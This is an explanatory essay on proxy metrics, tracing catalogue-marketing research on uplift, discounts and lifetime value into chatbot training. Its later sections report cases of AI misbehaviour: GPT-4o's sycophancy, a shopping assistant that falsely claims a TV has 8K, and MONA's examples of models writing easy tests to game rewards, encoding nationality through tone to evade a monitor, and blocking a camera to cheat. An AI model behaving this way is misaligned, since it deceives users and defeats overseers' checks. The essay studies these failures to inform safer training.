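GainSmarts earned 39% more than mailing everyone would have. That gain of $4,152 is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the winner's $50 lead over second place equals only about three average gifts. The model separated good prospects from bad ones only roughly. Judging by the totals, the people it chose gave 94 cents per letter on average, and the 40,037 people it left out would have given 58 cents, not far below the cost of writing to them.

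Nine of the 21 entries did worse than mailing everyone. Two of them, in 19th and 20th place, missed the large donors. They selected 50,475 and 42,270 people, each around half the list, and nobody they selected gave more than $100. The full list included a $500 gift, which alone made up almost 5% of the profit from mailing everyone. One would expect a ranking by response to miss large donors, though a poor estimate of gift size could have the same result.

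All the contestants knew that the organisers would score them on profit, but close to half of them would have served the charity better by using no model. Predicting money, like predicting uplift, brings the target closer to the goal but makes the estimates noisier. A charity with a weak model of gift size might do better with a propensity model, or with no model.

The contest had no hold-out group, so its profit figures include any gifts that people would have made without the letter. There were probably few of these, since the donors on the list had ignored a full year of appeals. The larger omission is that the score counted only one gift and ignored any later ones. The charity wanted to win back lapsed donors because the longer people go without giving, the less likely they are to give again. Suppose 4% of the people GainSmarts left out, or about 1,600, would have given. Mailing the whole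 group would have cost a net $4,152, or about $2.60 for each donor regained. If a regained donor's later gifts were worth more than that, mailing everyone was the better policy.

### Sales that come out of later months

Anderson, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics of Retail Advertising*, used a field experiment to measure how a retailer's advertising affected its later sales. They found that the long-run effect could be negative for the firm's best customers. They explain this by two opposing effects. Advertising can win purchases that would have gone to a competitor, but it can also lead people to buy now what they would have bought from the same firm later. The best customers already buy much of what they need from the firm, so it has fewer sales to win from competitors and more of its own to bring forward.

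Suppose a catalogue leads to 30 extra orders per 1,000 customers in the first month but 25 fewer over the following six months. With the earlier figures of $40 margin and $0.50 postage, the firm earns $1,200 of margin in the first month for $500 of postage. After seven months it has gained a net five orders, worth $200, and has lost $300 on the mailing. The firm could detect this loss with a hold-out group only if it kept tracking both groups after the campaign. If it stopped comparing them at six weeks, it would credit the catalogue with nearly all of the 30 orders.

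The best customers in the experiment also shifted their orders to the sales channel that matched the advertising. A manager who judged a catalogue by the orders in its own channel would count these shifted orders as new business too.

Discounts raise the same problem, and the evidence on them is more detailed. Anderson and Simester (2004), in *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers*, ran three experiments with a mail-order firm that sold durable goods with many of the features of books or software. Randomly chosen households received one of two catalogues that differed only in the sale prices of some items. The control version took roughly 30% off the regular price of these items, and the other took roughly 60% off. Afterwards the firm treated both groups alike, and the researchers tracked the later purchases of everyone who had bought from the test catalogue.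 Each cell below gives the control group first and the deep-discount group second.

| | Established customers | New customers, first test | New customers, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues mailed | 37,758 / 18,708 | about 148,700 each | 97,847 / 146,774 |
| Bought from the test catalogue | 2.02% / 3.19% | 0.20% / 0.38% | 0.23% / 0.40% |
| Later items per buyer | 7.67 / 6.89 | 1.59 / 1.82 | 0.99 / 1.33 |
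| Average price of later items | $95.51 / $84.86 | $95.94 / $92.30 | $106.36 / $95.49 |
| Months of tracking | 28 | 24 | 22 |

The deep discount worked in all three experiments when judged by the test catalogue alone. Among established customers, it raised the response rate by more than half and revenue per catalogue mailed from about $3.97 to $5.36. But over the next 28 months, the established customers who had bought at the deep discount spent $584.68 each, compared with $733.50 for buyers in the control group.

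That 20% difference overstates the harm. The firm assigned the catalogues at random, but customers chose whether to buy, and the deep discount drew in people who had been buying less. Buyers who received the deep discount had placed an average of 4.66 earlier orders, compared with 5.58 for buyers in the control group. When Anderson and Simester adjusted for purchase history, the fall in the number of items bought later shrank from 10.8% to 1.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

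The fall in price held up better after the same adjustment, with deep-discount buyers still choosing items that were $10.75 cheaper on average. The effect was strongest among people who used to pay high prices, who also bought more of their later items on sale. Anderson and Simester conclude that the discount had made them more sensitive to deals.

Comparing only the buyers can also make the discount look good. Per 1,000 catalogues mailed to established customers, those who bought from the test catalogue later spend a total of about $18,700 with the deep discount and $14,800 without it, only because more people bought. This figure is no more reliable than the other, because some of the extra buyers would have ordered from a later catalogue anyway. To measure the full effect, the firm would have to add up the later spending of everyone who received each version, including those who bought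 nothing from it.

The results for new customers are easier to interpret. The firm had rented their names from a mailing-list company. Such agreements generally allow one mailing, after which the firm must delete anyone who doesn't order, so households that ignored the test catalogue could seldom become customers later. Per 1,000 catalogues mailed, later revenue was about $630 with the deep discount and $310 without it in the first test, and about $510 and $240 in the second. Buyers offered the deep discount also bought more items later on average, although the increase was only marginally significant in the first test.

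For these customers, the immediate response understated the value of the discount. Anderson and Simester's explanation is that newcomers know little about a firm and may take a low price as a sign of good value in future, while regular customers can rely on their own experience. Evidence from established customers partly supports this, since those with few past orders and none recently behaved like newcomers, buying 3.18 later items after the deep discount and 2.45 without it. The result may not hold for other firms, because in two other product categories the customers who joined at larger discounts were worth less.

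A firm that set its prices by immediate response would discount too much for regular customers and too little for newcomers. Because these errors are opposite, no single correction to the response rate would fix both.

### The recency trap

Customers tend to become less likely to buy as recency, the time since their last purchase, grows. *Overcoming the "recency trap" in customer relationship management* (Neslin, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) describes how each period without a purchase can make one in the next period less likely, until the firm has in effect lost the customer. A firm that mails only its highest-scoring customers makes this worse, because it stops writing to people just as they begin to lapse.

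Neslin and colleagues propose choosing each mailing with the customer's later position in mind. A small example shows how this changes the calculation. Suppose customers who bought last season have a 50% chance of buying this season, those who skipped one season have a 20% chance, and those who skip two never return. An order brings a margin of $40, and a dollar next season is worth 90 cents today. Let V₁ be the value of a customer who bought last season and V₂ the value of one who skipped a season. Then

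V₁ = 0.5 × (40 + 0.9V₁) + 0.5 × 0.9V₂

V₂ = 0.2 × (40 + 0.9V₁).

In each line, the first bracket is what the firm gets if the customer buys, namely $40 now and a recent buyer next season. The last term in the first line covers the recent buyer who skips this season but may still come back. Solving the two equations gives V₁ = $50 and V₂ = $17.

An extra order from the recent buyer is worth about $70. The firm earns $40 immediately, and next season it has a customer worth $50 instead of $17, a difference worth $30 today. An extra order from the customer who skipped a season is worth about $85, because without it the firm loses that customer. At $0.50 a letter, the mailing pays if it raises the recent buyer's chance of ordering by at least 0.7 percentage points, or the other customer's by at least 0.6. Under the one-order rule, the increase would have to be at least 1.25 points for either customer.

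A propensity model ranks the recent buyer first, and in this example that ranking could still be right. The drifting customer is the better prospect only if a letter raises that customer's chance of buying at least 82% as much as it raises the recent buyer's. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* makes the general point that mailing someone who is unlikely to order now can pay if it makes a later order more likely. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis went on to test this idea in the field.

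The calculation assumes that a purchase prompted by a letter restores the customer to the 50% group. This would be true if buying builds a habit or reminds people that they like the firm. But a recent purchase may mainly be a sign that the customer is still interested. If so, a coupon can win one order from someone who has lost interest without reviving that interest, and the order is worth little more than its $40 margin, however much the customer's score rises afterwards. Purchase records alone can't easily separate the two explanations, because recent buyers would buy more under either. The firm can test them by sending an offer to a random sample of the drifting customers, then comparing the later purchases of everyone in the sample, including those who ignored the offer, with those of the customers it left alone.

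### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

A search engine can usually raise its income immediately by showing more advertisements on each results page. The added advertisements tend to be less relevant, and users who find them useless may start to ignore all advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness. They call the opposite change, in which good advertisements make users more willing to look at later ones, ads sightedness.

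Income from search advertising is the product of several quantities:

revenue = users × searches per user × advertisements per search × clicks per advertisement × price per click.

A short test in which Google shows more advertisements measures the change in the third factor and the immediate fall in the fourth. Suppose 20% more advertisements reduce clicks per advertisement by 8%, because the new ones are worse. Revenue rises by about 10%, since 1.20 × 0.92 = 1.104. If users then learn over several months to click another 12% less, revenue falls to about 3% below its starting level. The test accurately measured the weeks it covered but supported the wrong decision. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes the general problem that an experiment measures the effect while it runs, but the firm needs to know the effect after users have changed their behaviour in response.

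Running the test for longer doesn't solve this by itself, because the result still mixes the effect of the page with the effect of what users have learned. The Google researchers separated the two by showing random groups of users different advertisements for a period and then giving both groups the same page. Any difference in clicking on that page must come from the users. They also compared people who had seen the changed page for weeks with people seeing it for the first time that day.

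According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, the results persuaded Google to cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%, because showing fewer advertisements made less money in the short term but more in the long term. The evidence comes from Google's own staff, who had an interest in showing that treating users well is good for business. Still, giving up immediate revenue on that scale suggests that the company believed the result.

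Ads blindness qualifies the earlier contrast between a fixed mailing list and a language model that changes in training, because a firm's messages can change how people respond to later ones. Google's users learned to click less, and the catalogue firm's regular customers learned to wait for sales. A propensity model estimated from last year's behaviour is then out of date, partly because the campaigns it helped to choose have changed the customers. Customers' habits take months to change, whereas a language model's outputs can shift within a single training run.

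### Why lifetime value is still a proxy

Lifetime value deals with some of these problems because it counts later purchases and their size. But it is a forecast from past behaviour, which depended on how the firm was treating its customers.

In the recency example, a recent buyer was worth $50 partly because customers who skipped a season still came back 20% of the time. Suppose they came back because the firm kept sending them catalogues. If the firm stops mailing them to save postage and the return rate falls to 5%, a recent buyer is worth only about $39, even though the firm treats recent buyers as before. A customer's lifetime value therefore depends on the firm's mailing policy. If the firm uses values calculated under the old policy to choose a new one, those values may no longer apply.

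Past treatment can also make some customers look better than others. Suppose two groups of identical people would each place five orders a year per 100 people without catalogues, and each catalogue adds one order per 100 people. The firm sends the first group 12 catalogues a year and the second group two, so the first places 17 orders per 100 people and the second places seven. At a margin of $40 per order, that is $6.80 a year per person in the first group and $2.80 in the second. An analyst who looks only at purchases will conclude that the first group is more than twice as valuable and should get even more catalogues. But each catalogue brings in only 40 cents per person and costs 50 cents. Deducting that cost reverses the ranking, leaving 80 cents per person in the first group and $1.80 in the second, so the groups still look different even though the people are identical.

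This error can reinforce itself. The firm sends more catalogues to the group that looks valuable, the extra catalogues produce extra orders, and the next estimate appears to confirm the first. The neglected group buys less, so its estimated value falls. The forecasts may be quite accurate throughout, because they predict what each group will buy if the firm keeps treating it the same way.

To correct for past mailings, an analyst needs to know who received what. According to *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, many catalogue retailers didn't keep complete mailing histories, even though storing them is no harder than recording purchases. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis suspect the reason was that firms weren't using the histories. Complete records would help only partly, because firms have usually sent the most mail to the customers who already looked best. To separate the effect of the mail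 from the quality of the customer, the analyst also needs some random variation in who receives it.

The quantity that should guide a mailing is the difference it makes to lifetime value:

long-run uplift = lifetime value if mailed − lifetime value if not mailed.

A firm gains nothing by mailing a customer who is worth $500 either way, but it does gain by mailing one whose value rises from $5 to $8. This change in value is even harder to estimate than uplift in response, because spending varies far more than response does. The firm must also wait to measure it. Anderson and Simester needed about two years of purchases to find effects that the test catalogue's own sales had hidden. Few marketing managers can delay the next campaign that long, so firms look for early measures that predict the later ones.

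## Immediate approval against later benefit in chatbot training

Chatbot developers also rely on early measures. They can learn within seconds whether a user liked an answer, but it may take months to learn whether it helped, for example if someone quit a job on its advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve people's well-being, notes that the usual preference data come from single sessions and that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

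### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

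OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

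The company gave no weights, but an invented example shows that changing the weights can be enough to make training favour flattery, even if neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.24 lower than the candid one's. If it has 50%, the flattering answer's score is 0.15 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the share of flattering answers would be 8% in the first case and 82% in the second.

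Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company relied on the positive results and released the model despite the testers' concerns. Willison (2025) calls this the biggest miss in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account.

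An A/B test compares two versions, so it can measure the difference an update makes. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the company had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model trained this way should do well on those ratings, so the result was weak evidence that users were better off. A catalogue firm makes a similar mistake if it judges a deep discount by the orders from the discount catalogue.

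By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a post on the company's forum, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

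### Return visits

One possible remedy is to measure something later than a thumbs-up, such as whether users come back. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI also did this, with daily and weekly return rates becoming the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died.

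These cases can't show what part return rates played, since with so many users, some would have had a crisis anyway. The April update can't be the whole explanation either. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

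A return visit to a chatbot resembles a repeat purchase from a catalogue. Repeat purchases supply much of the profit a catalogue firm wants, but return visits are harder to interpret for a developer who wants to benefit users. Someone may come back because the last answer solved a problem, or because the chatbot always agrees with them. A very good answer may make another visit unnecessary. Measuring for longer therefore doesn't help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing. Return visits are still good for the company's business, and *Position* lists retention goals among the incentives that push developers towards pleasing users in the moment.

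After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own figures for the later GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy once they measure it, but these figures don't show how users fared afterwards.

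### Rating advice after seeing the result

People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, in which raters see the consequences of the advice before rating it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so a second language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve it by sounding confident.

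They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer has to choose between three products and has one absolute requirement. The assistant has a list of each product's price and features, and the customer must ask about them. The researchers define the customer's utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

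In one scenario, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77. A third set cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third set had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the set at $1,438.

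During training, a large language model played the customers and chose between the assistants of two shops in each of 10,000 comparisons. In one version, it chose straight after the conversations; in the other, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. With immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility fell to −0.71, which was worse for the customers than buying nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate, at least for outcomes this simple.

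Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why an A/B test can miss this problem. People rated the two assistants almost equally when the conversation ended, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to reject the worse one.

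The study took each person about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money. The later outcome came only a moment afterwards, when the researchers told buyers whether the product had the feature they needed. Advice about a marriage or a career has no such clear outcome, and simulating its effects would be much less reliable.

Hindsight feedback shows what happened after the advice but, like a response rate, doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. In another scenario, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another for $770 also had adjustable racks. The customer learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that reveals everything about all three products, which would expose the cheaper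 dishwasher, but real users seldom see every alternative.

### The case for a shorter horizon

Marketers who found short horizons costly began to optimise for later purchases, and hindsight feedback similarly shifts chatbot training towards later benefit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead propose optimising over short horizons for future AI systems that carry out long tasks.

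Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the rewards that follow it, so an action that achieves nothing useful can become more common because it sets up a high score later. The Google DeepMind team call this multi-step reward hacking, and it is hard to spot because each step may look harmless. They compare it with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A winning strategy in Go is good even if nobody understands it, because the reward is exactly the goal. When the reward is a proxy, a human overseer can't tell whether a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or exploits an error in the score.

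Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what training maximises at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval.

The overseer bases approval on how much they expect the action to help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but training encourages only steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

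The first experiment asked a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then a program. A second model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and had ten times the weight of the grade for the tests. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both get a grade of 0.9, worth 0.09 after weighting, and the program passes all of the easy tests but half of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total reward of 1.09 and thorough tests to 0.59, so training reinforces writing easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is 0.09 in both cases, so the model has no reason to prefer easy tests. In the experiment, models under ordinary training learned to write easy tests. They earned more reward than the MONA models, but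 their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then accepted or rejected each loan using only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For an applicant who earned $355 a year more than she spent, the model described a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh and "very little disposable income" when it listed her as English. With MONA, the model made roughly the best decisions possible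 without using nationality.

In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. The camera ended the episode after one box, but an agent that first blocked its view could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network agent, using data released by the DeepMind team. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

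The researchers designed these tasks to bring out multi-step hacking, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also had two agents bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Training over a long horizon can therefore produce such schemes, but it doesn't always do so.

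### What MONA costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise total reward. In the programming experiment the loss was harmless, since the extra reward came from cheating. But MONA would also miss a strategy like AlphaGo's move, whose merits no overseer could have seen in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, in which developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking. Developers may also be reluctant to use it later, because they would see the loss of performance but might not see the hacks it prevents.

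The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well that expert would do from each point onwards. In the grid experiment, the approval came from a known good policy, which real overseers won't have. Heath instead used approval from models trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

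### Whether the two lessons conflict

Here, "horizon" refers both to how far into the future an action's score covers and to whether that score depends on the action's results, actual or simulated.

| | How far ahead the score looks | Do later results feed back? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The current answer | No |
| MONA | The rest of the task | No, the overseer predicts them |
| Hindsight feedback | The user's decision and its outcome | Yes, in simulation |
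| Ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks | The rest of the task | Yes |
| Long-run mailing policy | Later purchases | Yes |

Marketers found that judging a campaign by its first few weeks is costly, and MONA's overseer is likewise supposed to think about the whole task. The two approaches differ in their use of observed results. Marketing firms learned a great deal from results they hadn't predicted, whereas MONA gives up this way of finding mistakes. The phone company in the churn experiment, for example, recommended plans that should have saved its customers money, and an overseer relying on foresight alone might well have approved the calls.

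Farquhar and colleagues have evidence that training a model on results can be dangerous. In a variant of the loan experiment, they kept MONA's short horizon but based the approval on results. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on that decision's score. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision. They cite this as a risk of hindsight feedback, where a simulated customer has a role similar to the fixed copy's.

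The shopping experiments don't show this problem, but they left little room for a scheme because each conversation led to one purchase with a checkable requirement. MONA can't prevent a false claim about a television or a flattering answer, because these earn their reward in a single step. Neither team tested its method on the other's problem. The GPT-4o episode looks much more like the problem Liang and colleagues studied. Standard chatbot training already scores one answer at a time, and no long-term plan is needed to explain why people click thumbs-up on flattery.

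A catalogue firm can learn from later results fairly safely because its policy can do little. With 12 mailing dates a year there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules for a customer, and a manager can see what any of them involves. The score is money received, which a schedule can raise only by getting people to buy. A language model that chooses between ten plausible words at each of 100 positions has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers. It can reassure, frighten or persuade the person it is talking to, who may also provide its later scores.

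Suppose users rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 every week for ten weeks, and compare three policies:

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives candid advice | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Flatters the user | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| Turns the user against other sources of advice | 3.5 | 4.8 | 45.4 |

Users dislike the third policy at first, but rate it highly once they have stopped listening to anyone else. Training on the ten-week total therefore favours it, while training on each week's rating alone gives the chatbot no reason to start it, because the first step lowers the rating. Flattery earns higher ratings than candour over either period, so a shorter horizon doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. Only a better scoring method can do that.

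The two lessons are therefore compatible when the policy has few options and can't easily influence the person or system that scores it. Marketing can also fail to meet these conditions. The mail-order firm's deep discounts made regular customers more sensitive to deals, and a marketer who let a program write its own messages and trained it on years of customer spending would face much the same risk as a chatbot developer. Training a chatbot directly on return visits would be especially risky because it would combine a long horizon, an almost unlimited choice of actions and a measure that rises when users become dependent. The reporting on OpenAI describes return rates as a measure of success, not as a training reward, but a company that keeps releasing whichever version brings more people back is also selecting for return visits, only more slowly.

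## What happens when an imperfect estimate is optimised

The failures described so far came mostly from measuring the wrong thing, such as all purchases instead of extra purchases, or approval instead of benefit. A firm or developer that measures the right thing still has only an estimate of it, and estimates contain errors. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

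### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

In a simple model, each of 100 candidates, which could be customers or answers to a prompt, has a score equal to its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the top scorer's true quality averages about 1.8.

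Gao and colleagues, whose result on independent normal noise came up earlier, give the exact formula. With quality and error both measured from a mean of zero, it is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error had three times the variance of the quality, the winner's quality would be only a quarter of its score.

A buyer who expected a quality of 3.5 will be disappointed with 1.8, but the selection was still well worthwhile because the average candidate's quality is 0. Choosing from more candidates helps further. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has a score of 5.4 and a true quality of 2.7. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the exaggerated scores, in this case by halving them.

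### Errors that turn a gain into a loss

Even a large error can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every output. Such a proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting by it can't systematically lower their quality. Harm depends on whether the errors move the wrong candidates to the top of the ranking.

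A few enormous errors can cause this. Suppose a score is exactly right for 999 in every 1,000 candidates, but the other one gets a bonus for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a misplaced decimal point. Every bonus is at least 10, and bonuses vary so much that the candidate with the largest one wins. The table compares the winner's average true quality under this scoring with the earlier case of normally distributed errors.

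| Number of candidates | Normal error in every score | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 candidates, the second kind of scoring works better because it is nearly always exact. But among 10,000 candidates, about ten receive an undeserved bonus. One of them almost always gets the top score, and its quality is no better than average. A check on a few hundred ordinary candidates would probably find nothing wrong with this scoring.

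Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain this contrast mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to the population average as selection becomes stricter. If the error is light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

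A KL penalty may not help either when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1,000 to one in a million of the starting model's answers, and the rest average zero. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time has an average reward of 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of 10 answers.

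Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and ran a search for texts with extreme rewards. Rewards for the language model's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The best text from the search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13, and doing so would have raised the average reward by only 0.03. They couldn't search all the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and other companies' reward models may behave differently. But the results suggest that heavy tails aren't the usual reason optimising a reward model lowers quality.

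They think a more likely reason is that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, candidates whose quality is between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else's score is exact. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Among 1,000 candidates, the best has a quality of about 3.2, but the highest score will almost certainly belong to a mediocre candidate whose quality is at most 1. Real scores can have uneven errors like these because there is more evidence about some options than about others.

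### An optimal mailing policy and its field test

A women's clothing catalogue firm encountered this problem when it tried to optimise its mailings. In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis used the purchase and mailing histories of about 1.73 million of the firm's customers. They described each customer by 13 variables, such as the time since the last purchase and the number of catalogues recently sent. They then divided active customers, those who had bought within three years, into 500 groups called states, so that customers in the same state had similar histories and expected profits. On each mailing date, the firm could mail either everyone in a state or no one in it.

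For each state and decision, the researchers used the firm's records to estimate the average profit until the next mailing date and the share of customers who then moved to each of the other states. The value of a decision is its immediate profit plus the discounted value of the states to which customers move, as in the earlier example of the recency trap. The algorithm starts with the firm's existing policy and calculates the value of every state under it. It then switches each state to the decision with the higher estimated value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

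The algorithm therefore favours decisions that look better in the records than they are. If mailing and not mailing are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. This overestimate then spreads to earlier states, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it.

To measure this effect, the researchers set aside 100,000 customers for validation. They calculated one policy from the other 1.64 million customers and another from just 100,000 of those, then used the validation group to re-estimate each policy's value. The table shows the value per customer at a monthly interest rate of 0.87%, or about 10% a year.

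| | Existing policy | New policy from 1.64 million customers | New policy from 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $141 | $260 | $275 |
| Corrected estimate | $140 | $249 | $235 |

The policy based on less data initially appeared better than the one based on more data, but it was worse. Its first estimate overstated its improvement over the existing policy by about 40%, compared with 10% for the policy based on more data. Both policies still beat the existing one after correction. Similarly, the highest-scoring of the 100 noisy candidates was worth less than its score but more than the average candidate.

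For the field test, the researchers divided 60,000 active customers by value into three groups of about 20,000. Within each group, they randomly assigned customers to the new policy or the existing one for six months, which included 12 mailing dates. They used a monthly interest rate of 3%, as the firm advised, and a policy calculated from the smaller sample because they lacked time. The table gives the difference between the new policy and the existing one.

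| | Low-value customers | Moderate-value customers | High-value customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month profit, predicted | −56% | −2% | 0% |
| Six-month profit, observed | −96% | 0% | −26% |
| Future value at the end, predicted | +22% | +7% | +5% |
| Future value at the end, after the test | +27% | +14% | −15% |
| Total, predicted | +11% | +5% | +3% |
| Total, after the test | +7% | +10% | −16% |

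The policy did reasonably well for low-value and moderate-value customers. It sent low-value customers more catalogues, accepting an immediate loss to gain later orders. Moderate-value customers moved to more valuable states without any loss of profit along the way. However, the policy didn't increase six-month profit in any of the three groups. The evidence of success therefore depends on forecasts, which the researchers' model produced from the states customers had reached by the end of the test.

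High-value customers received fewer catalogues under the new policy, and the lost sales cost more than the firm saved on mailing. The researchers traced this to a lack of data. The firm had mailed these customers more than 85% of the time, and in one state only 7% of the records showed what happened without a mailing. Nearly all the records without a mailing came from nine of the 108 mailing dates.

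That second fact may matter more than the first. If customers happened to buy well on those nine dates for some other reason, such as the season, not mailing would look better than it is in many states at once. Adding customers wouldn't remove this error, because their records would come from the same dates. The validation group's records also came from those dates, so it could correct for independent noise but not for a shared error.

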